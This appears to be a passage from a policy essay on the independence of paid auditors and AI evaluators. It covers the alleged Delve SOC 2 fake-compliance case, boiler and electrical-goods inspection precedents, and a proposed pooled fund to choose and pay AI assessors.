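In a SOC 2 report, the kind Goodfire obtained, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a supplier's security controls. The supplier pays for the report mainly to show it to customers, and may not care how thorough the accountants were. Delve, a startup that sells software for preparing these audits, promised to make the process much faster.

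In March 2026 an anonymous writer who claimed to work for a Delve client accused the company of faking compliance. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) alleges that the company supplied minutes of board meetings that never happened and wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, and that the audit firms approved those conclusions without real checks. *Delve sotto accusa per 'fake compliance'* (Blasting News, 2026) reports a further allegation that 493 of 494 leaked reports used nearly identical text.

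The writer also alleges that Delve asked for $15,000, then cut the price to $6,000 and added a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test, in which hired testers try to break into the client's systems. Even if everything else had cost nothing, the testers would have been paid only $30 an hour. Such a low price may be a sign that the work wasn't being done, as prices below the cost of an audit were in Gujarat.

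Delve denies the allegations in its *Response to Misleading Claims*. It says that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the reports, and that customers can choose their own auditor. It describes the minutes and policies as templates for customers to edit, and argues that reports naturally share wording because companies follow the same standards.

In a later post, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, apologises to customers and concedes that the company fell short of its own standards as it grew. Delve offered free re-audits, removed some audit firms from its network and stopped any automation that touched the audits. Kaushik also blames a "smear campaign" by an attacker who, he says, bought the product under false pretences and stole internal data. Y Combinator, the startup programme that had backed Delve, removed the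 company from its directory, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

The allegations are unproven. Theft would explain how the documents became public, but it wouldn't show whether they are genuine. Delve is right that shared wording proves little, since two companies can truthfully promise the same password rules. Identical risks, sample sizes and tests in audits of very different companies would be much harder to explain.

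The professional body for American accountants now asks its peer reviewers to look for that pattern. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, which doesn't mention Delve, describes the guidance, issued in May 2026. If a firm seems to work implausibly fast or shows other warning signs, the reviewer may compare about five of its SOC 2 audits with each other. Authorities that license AI evaluators could do the same with little effort, because comparing reports requires no access to the models. Such comparisons would catch copied work but not a carefully written report that left out the worst finding.

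### Boilers and electrical goods

Steam boilers are the most encouraging precedent. An 1865 boiler explosion at a brewery killed one person, injured several and led to Germany's first TÜV. Koivula and Tlaie write that a qualified technician could have spotted the fault, but regular inspections weren't yet common. TÜV organisations now inspect products from cars to medical devices. In the United States, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began inspecting and insuring boilers in 1866.

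Boiler insurers, like insurers of AI systems, paid for any fault the inspectors missed. Inspectors also had a measurable test, which was to fill a boiler with water at more than its working pressure and see whether it leaked. An owner whose boiler failed the test could lose the insurance.

Boiler explosions became much rarer over the following generations, but inspection explains only part of the decline. Steel and boiler design improved, and governments passed safety laws. Careful owners were also more likely to buy insurance, so insured boilers might have exploded less often even without inspections. No randomised trial separates these causes, so this is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment.

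Underwriters Laboratories (UL), founded in Chicago in 1894 with insurers' support, became the best-known American tester of electrical goods. Manufacturers pay it to test their products, as AI developers pay evaluators. Its example suggests that a test can be sound even when the client pays for it, if the standard is clear and other people have strong reasons to insist on it. Insurers wanted fewer fires, and a tester can heat a wire or overload a switch in front of witnesses. UL's inspectors also return to factories to check that the goods on sale match the sample that passed. AI developers update their models often, but no evaluator routinely checks that the model in use matches the one it tested.

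Boilers also exploded often enough for inspectors to learn which faults were dangerous and whether their work was helping. If a country had 100 explosions a year and inspection halved the number, the improvement would be obvious within a year or two. But suppose an AI catastrophe would happen once in 50 years on average, and evaluations halved the risk. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would rise from 82 per cent to 90 per cent, so evaluators could learn almost nothing from ten such years about whether their work was effective.

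Evaluators can learn from smaller failures, such as the Hugging Face attack, much as boiler inspectors could learn from a cracked plate. But nobody knows which small AI failures are early stages of a catastrophe, as a cracked plate is of an explosion. The AI Underwriting Company's combination of insurance and standards therefore follows the boiler precedent most closely for ordinary losses, which are frequent enough to count and small enough to insure.

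### A pooled fund for assessors

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. A company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, set minimum qualifications and approve testing methods. Assessors would have a protected way to report interference by a developer.

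The Gujarat trial supports the core of this plan, because the reform there also stopped audited companies from choosing and paying their auditors. It also suggests that assessors would be willing to take part. More auditors wanted to join the reformed system than it had room for, probably because it paid better. AI evaluators are scarcer, so a fund might have to pay them considerably more than developers do now.

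The proposal doesn't include routine re-checks or tie assessors' pay to accuracy. An assessor might still be lenient to avoid conflict, finish early or protect their chances of a job at the developer. The fund could set aside part of its budget for a second team to repeat some assessments from scratch, and give more work to assessors whose results that team confirmed.

Koivula and Tlaie also want assessors to rotate between developers. Gujarat's old system already limited an audit firm to three years with each plant, but reports were still unreliable because a plant that had to change auditors could pick another lenient one. Rotation should work better when the fund picks the replacement, but changing assessors too often would waste expertise. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's business, as they surely would at an AI developer.

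Voluntary contributions would leave developers with a good deal of power over the fund. In Gujarat, the researchers raised the money, so a plant that disliked its auditor couldn't cut off the funding. But a developer that provided a fifth of the fund's income could threaten to leave after a harsh report, so the fund would depend on its contributors much as an evaluator depends on its clients. A compulsory levy would remove that threat, but it would need a law.
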